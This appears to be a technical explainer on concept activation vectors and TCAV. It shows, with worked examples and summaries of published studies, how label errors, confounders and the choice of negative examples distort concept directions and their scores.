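Suppose 30 per cent of the songs in a music collection contain acoustic guitar. If listeners have tagged 80 per cent of those songs, only 8 per cent of the untagged songs contain it. If they have tagged 20 per cent, about 26 per cent of the untagged songs contain it, close to the 30 per cent expected in a random sample. Excluding tagged songs from the negatives therefore removes little of the label noise when a collection is sparsely tagged.

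Random negatives contain the concept at its base rate, so $b = p$ and, with correct positives, the factor is $1-p$. A concept present in 2 per cent of the pool loses only 2 per cent of its signal, too little to notice, but one present in half the pool loses half its signal and needs four times as many examples. If singing occurs in 80 per cent of a pop collection, a "singing" CAV made with random negatives keeps a fifth of its signal and needs 25 times as many examples. When only one set contains errors, Blanchard and colleagues treat the problem as equivalent to learning from positive and unlabelled examples, which is well studied in statistics.

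Base rates can differ between concepts within one project. In *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*, de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026) used drone surveys of French farmland to explain networks that predict where two groups of aquatic insects live. They built positive sets for 15 concepts, including hedgerows, ponds and conventional crops, and drew 1,450 random patches, each about 41 metres wide, from the same surveys as negatives. Conventional crops are the most common kind of crop, so many random patches probably contain them, while few are likely to contain a pond. The "conventional crop" CAV would then lose more of its signal than the "pond" CAV, even if the network represented both concepts equally well.

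Adding random negatives is easy but can't fully repair this loss. Wenkmann and Garreau's result that variance falls with the number of random negatives applies only to the error that the negatives contribute. If the two sets start with equal size and spread, even an unlimited supply of negatives removes only half of the total variance. That compensates for a factor of about 0.71, which corresponds to a base rate of 29 per cent. At higher base rates, the analyst needs more positives or checked negatives.

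### Errors with something in common

So far, the wrong examples have been typical of their true group. Now suppose that they all come from one particular group. In a collection of music clips, for instance, a share $a$ of those tagged "acoustic guitar" might really feature electric guitar. If $\mu_G$ is the mean activation of the electric-guitar clips and the negatives are clean, the expected vector is

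$$E[v] = (1-a)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) + a(\mu_G - \mu_0)$$

The second term is zero when the wrong positives look like ordinary negatives, as they do when the labelling errors are random. Otherwise, it pulls the vector towards whatever distinguishes electric-guitar clips from the negatives. The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so a larger collection tagged in the same way gives the same tilt, measured more precisely.

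As an example, suppose a layer has two units, and the mean activation is (0, 0) for the negatives, (2, 0) for acoustic-guitar clips and (0, 2) for electric-guitar clips. If a quarter of the positives are electric, the expected vector is 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2) = (1.5, 0.5). It lies about 18 degrees from the clean direction, with a cosine of 0.95. Scaled to length one, it is roughly (0.95, 0.32). The table applies this vector and the clean one, (1, 0), to four clips from the class "rock".

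| Rock clip | Gradient | Sensitivity with the clean CAV | Sensitivity with the tilted CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.2, 1) | −0.2 | 0.13 |
| B | (−0.1, 0.8) | −0.1 | 0.16 |
| C | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| D | (−0.5, 0.6) | −0.5 | −0.28 |

The faulty tags raise the TCAV score from 0.25 to 0.75, because the "rock" logit depends strongly on electric guitar and the CAV now includes some of the electric guitar direction. The analyst would conclude that acoustic guitar counts toward "rock" for most clips, instead of against it as with clean labels. The same share of random errors would have left the expected score at 0.25.

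A significance test does not detect this error, because every run contains the electric-guitar clips, and adding data only makes the wrong result look more certain. Random and systematic errors can occur at the same rate, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to whether a concept dataset is usable.

Some labels correctly describe a place even though the input image doesn't show the labelled concept. De la Brosse and colleagues took the positions of streams and ponds from maps, since many of them lie under trees or are too small to see from a drone. If a network can't detect the water in such a patch, the patch works like a mislabelled positive example. Because many of these patches contain trees, a "water" CAV could shift towards woodland.

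Missing tags can also be systematic. Listeners are more likely to tag an acoustic guitar that plays alone than one that is hard to hear behind drums and vocals. The positives mislabelled as negatives are then mostly full-band recordings, so the CAV points partly towards sparse arrangements. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the difference-of-means vector points along a mixture of two concepts if the labels for one correlate with the other.

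### What happens when researchers add wrong labels

Few experiments have put wrong labels into a concept dataset and measured the effect on a TCAV score. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the derivation, using language models, in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They studied steering, which means adding a difference-of-means vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For each of six behaviours, such as seeking power or favouring short-term rewards, they computed a vector from 800 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair showed the behaviour and the other did not. They then corrupted up to 40 per cent of the pairs in different ways and compared each resulting vector with the clean one.

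Swapping the two answers in a share $s$ of the pairs makes $a$ and $b$ both equal to $s$, so the predicted factor is $1-2s$, which is 0.6 for 20 per cent and 0.2 for 40 per cent. As predicted, the vectors became much shorter but hardly changed direction. For most behaviours, steering became clearly weaker once more than 20 per cent of the pairs were wrong. Anderson and colleagues note that adjusting the steering strength would almost completely correct this. TCAV makes this adjustment automatically because it scales every CAV to length one.

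Replacing pairs with strings of random characters also shortened the vector without changing its direction, but by less than swapping did. Random strings that are equally common in both sets add the same amount to both means, so they cancel when the means are subtracted. This leaves a factor of $1-s$ instead of $1-2s$. If only one set contained random strings, they would not cancel.

When the replacement pairs all came from a different behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour. In the smallest of the three models, steering with this vector often strengthened the unwanted behaviour as well. The effect was clearest when the two behaviours had nearly opposite vectors. When the vectors were similar, the changes were smaller, and the corruption sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour.

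The team repeated some of the tests with 8,068 pairs, about ten times as many, to see whether more data would help. The results varied less from run to run, but the corruption did as much harm as before. Extra examples cannot remove the tilt that the foreign behaviour gives the vector, and they do not restore the length the vector loses when answers are swapped.

The experiment is a good check on the algebra but a lenient test of random label errors, because its 800 matched pairs give a far more stable direction than the 50 or so positive examples of a typical image concept. With so few examples, the same share of wrong labels would turn the vector more. The experiment also did not include TCAV scores.

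They tested a repair that replaces the ordinary mean with a robust one, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre of their set. For swapped answers, this restored much of the vector's length but barely improved its direction, so TCAV would gain little. The repair worked better when the wrong pairs came from a nearly opposite behaviour. When they came from a similar behaviour, it was unreliable, and in one case it moved the vector closer to the unwanted behaviour, apparently because it treated correct examples as the outliers.

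Other experiments train linear classifiers on language-model activations with some labels flipped. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) flipped 5, 10 and 15 per cent of the labels and found only a slight fall in the correlation between the classifiers' outputs and the features under evaluation. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to 50 per cent across 113 datasets and tested on clean labels. They compared ordinary logistic regression with classifiers that used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a large set of features that are mostly zero. On average, the classifiers using these features did no better. Both studies scored the classifiers' outputs, and those scores can stay high while the direction of the weight vector changes.

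### Concept bottleneck models

There is more evidence on concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a list of concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone. For example, such a network might classify a bird as a particular species of gull because it predicted "grey body" and "orange beak". The network learns from concept labels during training, so wrong labels affect the network itself.

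Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label with a fixed probability. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 200 species and 112 concepts, species accuracy was 74.3 per cent with clean labels. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels reduced it by 16.6 per cent. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, and to 4.0 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, flipping 30 per cent of the labels reduced accuracy by 9.4 per cent.

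Average accuracy on the concepts themselves fell far less, from 96.5 to 85.4 per cent at the highest noise level. Most of the loss came from about 23 per cent of the concepts, whose accuracy fell to 39.6 per cent, while the rest stayed at 98.6 per cent. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for recognising the species were all in this 23 per cent.

Park and colleagues suggest that rare concepts do worse because flipping labels makes all concepts look about equally common. The algebra supports this. If a concept is present in one image in ten and 40 per cent of labels are flipped, 86 per cent of the images labelled positive are wrong, and the factor is 0.07. For a concept present in half the images, the factor is 0.20.

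These losses do not carry over directly to CAVs, for several reasons:

- The wrong labels reshape a bottleneck model's internal representation. A CAV comes from a finished network, whose activations stay the same whatever the labels.
- A bottleneck model combines many concepts to choose a class, so small errors in each can add up to a wrong answer. A CAV concerns one concept.
- The figures measure how often the network names the right class, whereas a TCAV score measures the sign of a sensitivity. A 16.6 per cent loss in the one has no fixed equivalent in the other.
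- Bottleneck models learn from thousands of labelled images. A CAV may rest on 50 positives, and random errors do more damage in a small set.

The first two reasons suggest that label noise should harm CAVs less, and the last suggests that it may harm them more, so the figures are not a reliable upper limit on the harm. They also vary between studies of the same bird dataset, CUB. Penaloza and colleagues flipped CUB labels according to how sure the annotators had been, from 10 per cent of the most confident labels to 40 per cent of the least confident. Accuracy with ordinary training fell only from 75.3 to 73.3 per cent.

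Their remedy is preference-based training, adapted from a method for teaching language models which of two answers people prefer. For each concept, the network guesses at random according to its current probabilities, and training moves it towards the label only if the guess differs from the label. The method thus assumes only that the label is better than the guess, whereas ordinary training treats every label as correct and learns from all of them.

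Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the updates in preference-based training no more than they distort those in ordinary training. This guarantee is limited because the method also shrinks the updates from correct labels. The experiments are more convincing. With the confidence-based errors, preference-based training reached 79.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.3 per cent for ordinary training. Much of that advantage does not depend on the added errors, since the accuracies without them were 80.0 and 75.3 per cent.

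Park and colleagues tried different remedies. With a fifth of the labels flipped, sharpness-aware training, which favours network weights that still work well after small changes, raised species accuracy on CUB from about 50 to 54 per cent. Accuracy rose to 85 per cent when a person also corrected the ten concepts with the most uncertain predictions for each image.

None of these training methods can repair a difference-of-means vector, because it is computed by averaging, without training. An analyst could try preference-based training when fitting a classifier vector, but Penaloza and colleagues tested it only on bottleneck models and closely related ones.

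## What happens when the positives share more than the concept?

A CAV can capture more than its concept even when every label is correct. For example, if most of the positive clips for "acoustic guitar" also contain singing and most of the negatives don't, the CAV will point partly towards singing. Singing is then a confounder, an attribute other than the concept that is more common in one set than in the other.

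### The confounding term

Suppose singing occurs in a share $p_1$ of the positives and a share $p_0$ of the negatives. Let $m$ be the mean activation of clips with neither guitar nor singing, $u$ the change in that mean when a guitar is present, and $w$ the change when singing is present. If the two changes simply add up, the positives have an expected mean of $m + u + p_1 w$ and the negatives one of $m + p_0 w$. Subtracting gives

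$$E[v] = u + (p_1 - p_0)\,w$$

The expected difference-of-means vector is the guitar direction plus a share of the singing direction. Singing in 70 per cent of both sets would cancel, so only the gap between the two shares matters. For an input with gradient $g$, the sensitivity splits in the same way:

$$g \cdot E[v] = g \cdot u + (p_1 - p_0)\,(g \cdot w)$$

If every clip in a class "pop" has a sensitivity of −0.3 to the guitar direction and +1 to the singing direction, guitar counts against "pop" and its TCAV score should be 0. But if 70 per cent of the positives and 20 per cent of the negatives contain singing, the measured sensitivity is −0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = +0.2 for every clip, so the score is 1. In this example, any gap above 0.3 between the two proportions reverses the result.

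Collecting more clips in the same way makes the wrong answer more likely. The table gives the chance that one pop clip's sensitivity comes out positive, which is wrong. It assumes that the dot products of the clip's gradient with single examples have a standard deviation of 2 within each set, and that the analyst redraws both sets for every run.

| Examples in each set | Singing equally common in both sets | Singing in 70% of positives and 20% of negatives |
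|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 69% |
| 200 | 7% | 84% |
| 800 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 3,200 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

With 50 examples in each set, the confounded CAV still gives the right sign in about three out of ten runs because of noise, but with 3,200 it almost never does.

More examples do shrink a gap that arises by chance. If half of all clips contain singing, with or without a guitar, the share with singing will typically differ by about 10 percentage points between two random sets of 50. With 500 clips in each set, the typical difference is about 3 points.

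### The same effect in photographs

Schnoor and colleagues measured the effect on the CUB bird photographs. An attribute such as beak colour is more common in some species than in others, so a CAV for the attribute can also encode the species that usually have it. They built two reference directions from a separate batch of photographs. The pooled reference is the mean of all images with the attribute minus the mean of all images without it. For the species-balanced reference, they took this difference within each species and then averaged the differences, with equal weight for each contributing species.

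They then learned difference-of-means vectors from 40, 160 or 400 images, with 250 fresh draws at each size, for ten attributes, ten species and three training runs of the network. The scores varied less between draws when more images were used. But for some of the scoring methods, which replace TCAV's yes-or-no count with a graded one, the error against the species-balanced reference rose modestly. Schnoor and colleagues explain that the systematic difference between the two directions becomes more visible as sampling noise falls. Noise pulls the average score towards 0.5, so a small sample's score can be closer to the balanced score than a large sample's, which is close to the pooled score.

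For some attributes and species, the two references also gave considerably different shares of images with positive sensitivity. The balanced reference is probably the better guide to the attribute itself, but it isn't ground truth, because balancing by species doesn't remove other differences within a species. For example, if a bird's belly colour is visible mainly in photos taken from below, the difference between positives and negatives of that species will include the camera angle.

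Photographs contain many such attributes at once, and nobody lists them all. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore tested how well a classifier can detect an object using only the things that usually appear with it. They trained a classifier for, say, "horse" and ran it on images labelled as having no horse until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them. They then used those 50 images as the positive set for a second classifier. On average, the second classifier reached 74 per cent accuracy on new images, not far below the ordinary classifier's 81 per cent.

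The two CAVs for an object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". The 0.62 probably overstates the role of correlated features, because the first classifier was used to select the images for the second, and both used the same negatives. The 74 per cent accuracy is stronger evidence, since it comes from new images. Some of the features the second classifier learned may still belong to the concept, since cows and horses, for example, both have legs and a tail.

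### Correlated examples or an overlapping representation?

A CAV that also encodes a second concept is entangled with it. The entanglement may come from the concept dataset, as in the guitar example, in which case closing the gap between $p_1$ and $p_0$ removes it. It may also come from the network. Suppose guitars and singing usually occurred together in the network's training music, and the unit that singing activates, the second of two, came to respond to guitars as well. Adding a guitar then moves the activations by $u = (1, 0.5)$. Even a perfectly balanced concept dataset will give the vector $(1, 0.5)$, whose cosine with the singing direction $(0, 1)$ is 0.45.

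In that second case, the CAV accurately captures the direction in which the activations move when a guitar appears. But the layer does not separate guitar from singing, so it would be a mistake to read the CAV's score as the effect of guitar alone.

Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement with Elements, their synthetic pictures of four objects. For this experiment they used a simple version with three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid). The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", and one picture can belong to several classes. The team trained a small image network on each of three versions of the data:

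- In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In the second, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- In the third, all red objects are triangles and all triangles are red.

They then averaged the cosine similarities between the CAVs for each pair of concepts. "Red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third version, the red and triangle CAVs were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

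The team also multiplied the CAVs by the activations of new pictures. Triangle pictures scored no higher than random pictures on the red CAV in the first version, but scored higher in the other two.

Nicolson and colleagues attribute the rising similarity to the growing link between red and triangle. However, their design changes the training data and the concept dataset together, so it can't separate their effects. Every object in a positive picture for "red" is red, and the other properties follow the rules of that version. In the second version, the red positives therefore contain only triangles.

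In the study, 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures contain a striped triangle, which gives a rough estimate of the gap. If the four objects in a picture are independent and the three textures equally common, triangles make up about 45 per cent of the objects in the random negatives. They make up all the objects in the red positives, so the gap is about 0.55. In the first version, triangles are a quarter of the objects in both sets, so the gap is zero. In the third, the positives for "red" and for "triangle" are the same kind of picture, so their CAVs would differ only by sampling noise, whatever the network had learned. Testing the second network with red squares and red circles among the positives would isolate the network's own contribution.

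### Did the network use red?

The entangled CAVs changed the TCAV scores. Membership in the class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles, so "red" should have a low or insignificant score. With the first version of the data, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but with the second version, "red" also had a high score.

Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle. Many of those triangles must have been green or blue, so the network did not need red to recognise the class.

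That is weaker evidence than it looks. In the second version every red object is a triangle, so the rules "striped and triangular" and "striped, and triangular or red" give the same answer for every possible picture, and a network that used red as an extra cue would make no mistakes on the test. Accuracy also depends only on which side of the threshold an output falls, whereas TCAV responds to any change in the logit. Red could raise the logit for "striped triangles" in every picture without changing any classification.

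Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier may use a correlated feature even when it could reach 100 per cent accuracy without it. Their proof covers linear classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, which is a simpler case than a whole network.

A better test changes the colour and nothing else. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, did this with pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. The team then flipped the colour of each test bar, kept its position and width, and compared the network's outputs. The causal concept effect is the average difference:

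$$\text{CaCE} = E[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - E[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the network's output for picture $I$, and $do(C = 1)$ means the experimenter sets the concept $C$, in this case green, instead of waiting for it to occur.

With enough training data, the network made the same prediction for both colours, and the causal concept effect was zero. The TCAV score for colour was still 1.0. For a network trained on bars with colour and orientation balanced, TCAV gave colour no importance.

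The confounding term explains the score of 1.0. If the colour examples had the same mix as the training data, 90 per cent of the green bars and 10 per cent of the red bars were vertical, a difference of 0.8. When the sensitivity to colour is 0, the measured sensitivity is 0.8 times the sensitivity to "vertical", which is positive for the class of vertical bars.

Flipping the colour rules out the rival explanation that accuracy alone can't rule out in the Elements experiment. However, Goyal and colleagues compared outputs, while TCAV uses logits. When a network is already confident, a logit can rise from 8 to 9 while the output moves only from 0.9997 to 0.9999. Comparing the network's logits for the two pictures would show whether flipping the colour changes them.

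### Why a CAV for red also encodes "not blue"

In Elements, the CAVs for different colours had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the red CAV means "red, not green and not blue", and they suggest that training favours opposed directions for mutually exclusive concepts. Training may do this, but the choice of examples would produce the same pattern even if it didn't.

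Suppose the network gives red, green and blue three perpendicular directions $r$, $g$ and $b$ of equal length. The positives for "red" contain only red objects, while a third of the objects in the random negatives are red, a third green and a third blue. The difference of means is

$$r - \tfrac{1}{3}(r + g + b) = \tfrac{1}{3}(2r - g - b)$$

Blue is a confounder here, with $p_1 = 0$ and $p_0 = 1/3$, so the gap is −1/3. The CAV for blue is $\tfrac{1}{3}(2b - r - g)$, and its cosine with the red CAV is −0.5. For $K$ equally common colours, the cosine is $-1/(K-1)$, so six colours would give only −0.2. This fits the weaker negative similarities that Nicolson and colleagues found for the standard version of Elements, which has six colours. They too suspected that the number of concepts in each group was the reason.

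The hidden "not blue" can produce a score on its own. Suppose a class's logit falls when blue is present and does not depend on red or green. In the coordinates $r$, $g$ and $b$, its gradient is (0, 0, −1). The dot product with the red CAV, (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), is +1/3 for every input, so the score for "red" is 1. An analyst would report that red supports the class, although the logit depends only on blue.

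Nicolson and colleagues expect such groups to be rare in natural photographs, where a few mutually exclusive concepts seldom cover every image. Instruments playing solo, or the stages of a disease, come closer to this pattern.

### Closing the gap

If the analyst knows the confounder and has labels for it, several methods remove it from the expected vector. Balanced sampling picks the examples so that singing is equally common in both sets. Matching pairs each guitar clip with a clip that has no guitar but is alike in singing. A stratified difference sorts the clips into groups with and without singing, takes the difference of means inside each group and averages the results:

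$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar a^{+}_{\text{sung}} - \bar a^{-}_{\text{sung}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar a^{+}_{\text{unsung}} - \bar a^{-}_{\text{unsung}}\right)$$

Each $\bar a$ is a mean activation, with + for clips that have a guitar and − for clips that don't. Singing is constant within each bracket, so each bracket has the expected value $u$, and so does their average. In the pop example, the sensitivity returns to −0.3 and the score to 0. If a guitar changes the activations differently in sung and unsung music, the two brackets differ, and the weights determine what kind of average the CAV represents.

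Matching uses less of the data than the stratified difference does. With 50 clips in each set and the shares from the example, 35 positives are sung and 15 unsung, while 10 negatives are sung and 40 unsung. Matching yields 10 sung pairs and 15 unsung pairs, which leaves out half of the clips. The stratified difference uses all 100 clips and, if the clips vary equally in all four groups, is about as precise as 36 balanced clips in each set. The 10 sung negatives limit its precision most. Adding 25 sung clips without guitar would make it about as precise as 54 balanced clips in each set.

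The most extreme way to stratify is to draw all examples from one group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends this for CAVs that represent a shortcut, such as a watermark that is usually bolder on photographs of smiling people than on others. Drawing both the positives and the negatives from photographs labelled "smiling" prevents the CAV from encoding the smile. Both sets must still represent that class, which is difficult when few pictures lack the shortcut.

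All of these remedies need labels for the confounder. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) notes the same limit in comparisons of treated and untreated patients, where matched pairs balance the measured confounders but may leave others unbalanced. Similarly, guitar clips matched with negatives on singing may still come from older recordings. A small dataset also has too few examples to balance many attributes at once, since five yes-or-no attributes would split perhaps 50 positives into 32 groups.

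### Balance is not enough for a classifier vector

When a confounder is equally common in the positives and negatives, it drops out of the expected difference of means, but a classifier vector may still contain it. Kumar and colleagues show that the examples closest to the classifier's boundary matter most. Their result holds even when the concept and the confounder occupy separate units and the concept's unit alone separates the sets perfectly.

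In a small example, the first unit carries the concept and the second carries the confounder, which is present when the second unit's value is positive.

| Set | Near the boundary | Far from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Negatives | (−1, −1) | (−3, 1) |

The confounder is present in half of the positives and half of the negatives, so the gap is zero. The difference of means is (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0), which points along the concept alone. A classifier that keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples instead chooses the direction (1, 1), which gives the confounder as much weight as the concept. With this direction, scaled to length one, all four examples lie about 1.41 from the boundary, and no other direction does better. With the direction (1, 0), the nearest examples lie only 1 away.

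### Separating the vectors afterwards

Analysts who already have a set of tangled CAVs can try to pull them apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties often occur together because both are common in pictures of men. The CAVs for such pairs point in similar directions. Their method adjusts all the CAVs at once to minimise

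$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert CC^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2$$

The first term keeps each CAV close to the data. In the second, the rows of $C$ are the CAVs, so the entries of $CC^{\top}$ are their cosine similarities, and the matrix would equal the identity $I$ if all the CAVs were perpendicular to each other. $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method pushes them to be perpendicular.

The CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular, both on CelebA and on synthetic birds for which the team had paired 70 per cent of each beak type with one type of tail. The average AUC for detecting the concepts fell only slightly, although AUC rose for "pale skin" and dropped for "young". The average collapsed when $\alpha$ was very large. AUC is a doubtful check here because the test pictures contain the same correlations as the examples, so a CAV that also encodes beards can still detect neckties well.

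Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They stamped a date on 40 per cent of the portraits of blonde people and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that a network would learn the stamp as a shortcut. They also drew a white box on half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the unstamped ones. They then removed the stamp's direction from the activations and tested the network on clean pictures and on pictures that all carried the stamp. Removing the original CAV helped a little on the stamped pictures but clearly reduced accuracy on the clean ones. When they removed the perpendicular CAV instead, the network did well on both.

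The method assumes that the true directions are perpendicular, and it does not identify which CAV is wrong. Let $u$ and $w$ be perpendicular and of equal length. If the guitar CAV is $u + 0.5w$ and the singing CAV is $w + 0.5u$, turning both by the same angle until they are perpendicular recovers the directions of $u$ and $w$ exactly. But if the singing CAV was already $w$, the same procedure leaves the guitar CAV about 13 degrees from $u$ and tilts the singing CAV about 13 degrees away from $w$. And if a network represents two concepts in overlapping directions, forcing their CAVs to be perpendicular makes accurate CAVs inaccurate.

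### Concepts that never occur apart

None of this helps if the two concepts always occur together. In the third version of Elements, every object in the positives for "red" is a red triangle, and so is a share $p_0$ of the objects in the random negatives. If $u$ now stands for the red direction and $w$ for the triangle direction, the expected vector is $(1 - p_0)(u + w)$, which points along $u + w$ however common red triangles are among the negatives. The "triangle" dataset gives the same direction. Stratifying requires red objects that aren't triangles and triangles that aren't red, and the source has neither, no matter how many pictures are drawn from it.

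An analyst can create the missing examples, since a program that draws red triangles can also draw red squares. But a network trained on the third version has never processed a red square, so its activations for one may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary pictures. Training also didn't require the network to represent colour and shape separately, so it may have no separate direction for red.

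Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of photographs that differ in one concept. They warn that such a model can also learn the correlation and, for instance, add a car when the intended change is to add a bicycle. They also point out that changing one concept while holding the others fixed may be impossible if the concepts exclude each other. For example, an object can't turn blue and stay red. If no examples separate red from triangle, the accurate label for the CAV is "red triangle", and its score can't be divided between the colour and the shape.

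## Which negatives should be used?

The same positive set can give CAVs with different meanings, depending on which negatives the analyst uses. Analysts choose among four kinds of negatives, and the table shows what a positive sensitivity means with each kind for the concept "acoustic guitar".

| Negatives | For "acoustic guitar" | The logit rises when the activations move |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Clips drawn from the whole collection | from an average clip towards an average guitar clip |
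| Labelled-absent | Clips that an annotator has marked as having no acoustic guitar | from an average clip without guitar towards an average guitar clip |
| Rival concepts | Clips of banjo, harp and piano | from other instruments towards guitar |
| Matched | The same songs, mixed without the guitar track | from a song without its guitar towards the same song with it |

Only matched negatives isolate the guitar. An average guitar clip may differ from the other three kinds in many ways besides the guitar.

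### Random and labelled-absent negatives

Random negatives and negatives labelled as lacking the concept often give the same CAV direction. Random negatives that contain the concept only shorten the expected difference-of-means vector, provided the positives are typical of the concept's examples in the pool from which the negatives are drawn. Labelled negatives avoid this shortening, which makes the CAV more precise.

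They do not remove the concept's usual surroundings, which still influenced the CAVs that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues learned with labelled-absent negatives.

There can also be too few examples labelled as lacking the concept to give each run its own negatives. If an annotator has marked 100 images as lacking the concept and each run draws 70 of them at random, two runs share 49 negatives on average. Their scores will agree more closely than scores from separate sets of negatives would, so the significance test can make the result look too certain.

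### Rival concepts

Relative CAVs, which use rival concepts as negatives, are still used. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing saliency maps of concepts, takes each concept's negatives from image regions that show the other concepts, and computes a difference of means. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs to compare the signs of diabetic eye disease that a network relied on to grade photographs of the retina.

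This design ties the scores of the concepts together. With $K$ concepts and equally many examples of each, the CAV for concept $k$ is

$$v_k = \mu_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k}\mu_j$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean activation of that concept's examples. These $K$ vectors add up to zero, and so do their sensitivities for any one input. The sensitivities therefore can't all be positive, even if every concept raises the logit.

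Suppose that the dot product of a gradient with the mean activation is 6 for striped images, 5 for dotted, 1 for meshed and 0 for random ones. With random negatives, all three textures have positive sensitivity. With rival negatives, the sensitivities are 3 for striped, 1.5 for dotted and −4.5 for meshed. If this holds for every image in the class, the score for "meshed" falls from 1 to 0, although meshed textures still raise the logit compared with an average image. A concept with a low relative score therefore supports the class less than its rivals do, but may still support it.

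### Matched negatives

Matched negatives are easiest to make when the analyst can add the concept to an existing example. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, did this for two shortcuts that image classifiers can learn. They added a green box to synthetic pictures of birds and a bright reflection to photographs of skin lesions, and used the unedited pictures as negatives. For comparison, they also learned CAVs from ordinary images with and without the shortcut. They then measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and the change in activations that the edit produced:

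| CAV | Birds, matched | Birds, ordinary | Skin, matched | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.824 | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.469 |
| Classifier vector | 0.101 | 0.042 | 0.343 | 0.328 |

Matching the negatives to the positives brought the difference-of-means vectors much closer to the measured change. But the test favours matched negatives, because a difference of means over matched pairs is the average of the changes within the pairs. Matching made almost no difference for classifier vectors on skin images.

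An edit can also change more than the concept. Bareeva and colleagues note that the green box sometimes hides the bird's beak, so the activations may also reflect a missing beak. They expect large sets of pairs to reduce this problem. More pairs help if the box hides different things in different pictures, but if it always covered the beak, the CAV would also encode the missing beak, however many pairs there were.

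Editing can also leave traces. If the analyst pastes an object into every positive and saves the result, the positives have been through an extra round of processing that the negatives have not. Saving the negatives again with the same software and settings removes that difference.

### When the two sets come from different collections

A similar but larger problem arises when the positives come from one collection and the negatives from another. If the striped photographs come from a search engine and the negatives from ImageNet, the source is completely confounded with the concept, and the CAV can encode "search-engine picture" along with "striped". Accuracy on held-out images does not reveal this if those images have the same split between sources.

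Neural networks are good at recognising which collection an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained five kinds of network to do this, and four were right more than 80 per cent of the time. The study also tested 20 human experts, who averaged 45.4 per cent when choosing among three collections (cited in Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026, *What Are We Really Measuring?*). A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent.

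Those networks were fully trained on the task. Saleknia and Sabokrou also ran a test closer to a CAV, fitting a linear classifier to the features of DINOv2, an image network trained on unlabelled images, without changing the network. With three collections, the classifier identified the right one for 66.9 per cent of images, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. With five, it reached 48.9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It was trained on 10,000 images from each collection, far more than most concept datasets contain.

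Much of the difference between the collections is unrelated to what the pictures show. The collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing an image to a standard size leaves faint traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in only one of the three collections. Their fully trained networks assigned 75 to 83 per cent of the textures to that collection.

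When the pair grouped images by their DINOv2 features without using source labels, the groups matched the collections for only 47 per cent of images, and they conclude that the collections differ little in content. This does not rule out a problem for TCAV, because the analyst labels the two sets, and a classifier can use even a faint difference that lines up with the labels.

Compression and sharpening also leave traces in a network's features. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 image networks in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. A linear classifier could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80 per cent of the time from the features of some networks trained on captioned pictures. Networks trained on unlabelled pictures generally retained less of this information, perhaps because their training altered the pictures more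 heavily.

Ramos and colleagues then classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar features. For the more sensitive networks, accuracy changed considerably when the processing was correlated with the class labels. When they assigned the processing at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all images were processed identically. Mixed processing is therefore a minor problem as long as the mixture is the same in both sets.

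These studies did not compute TCAV scores. According to the confounding formula, a difference in source between the concept examples and the negatives changes a difference-of-means sensitivity only if the class logit responds to it, so a CAV can encode the source without giving a wrong score. Analysts rarely know in advance whether the logit responds, so it is safer to draw both sets from one collection. If that isn't possible, both sets should contain the same mixture of collections.

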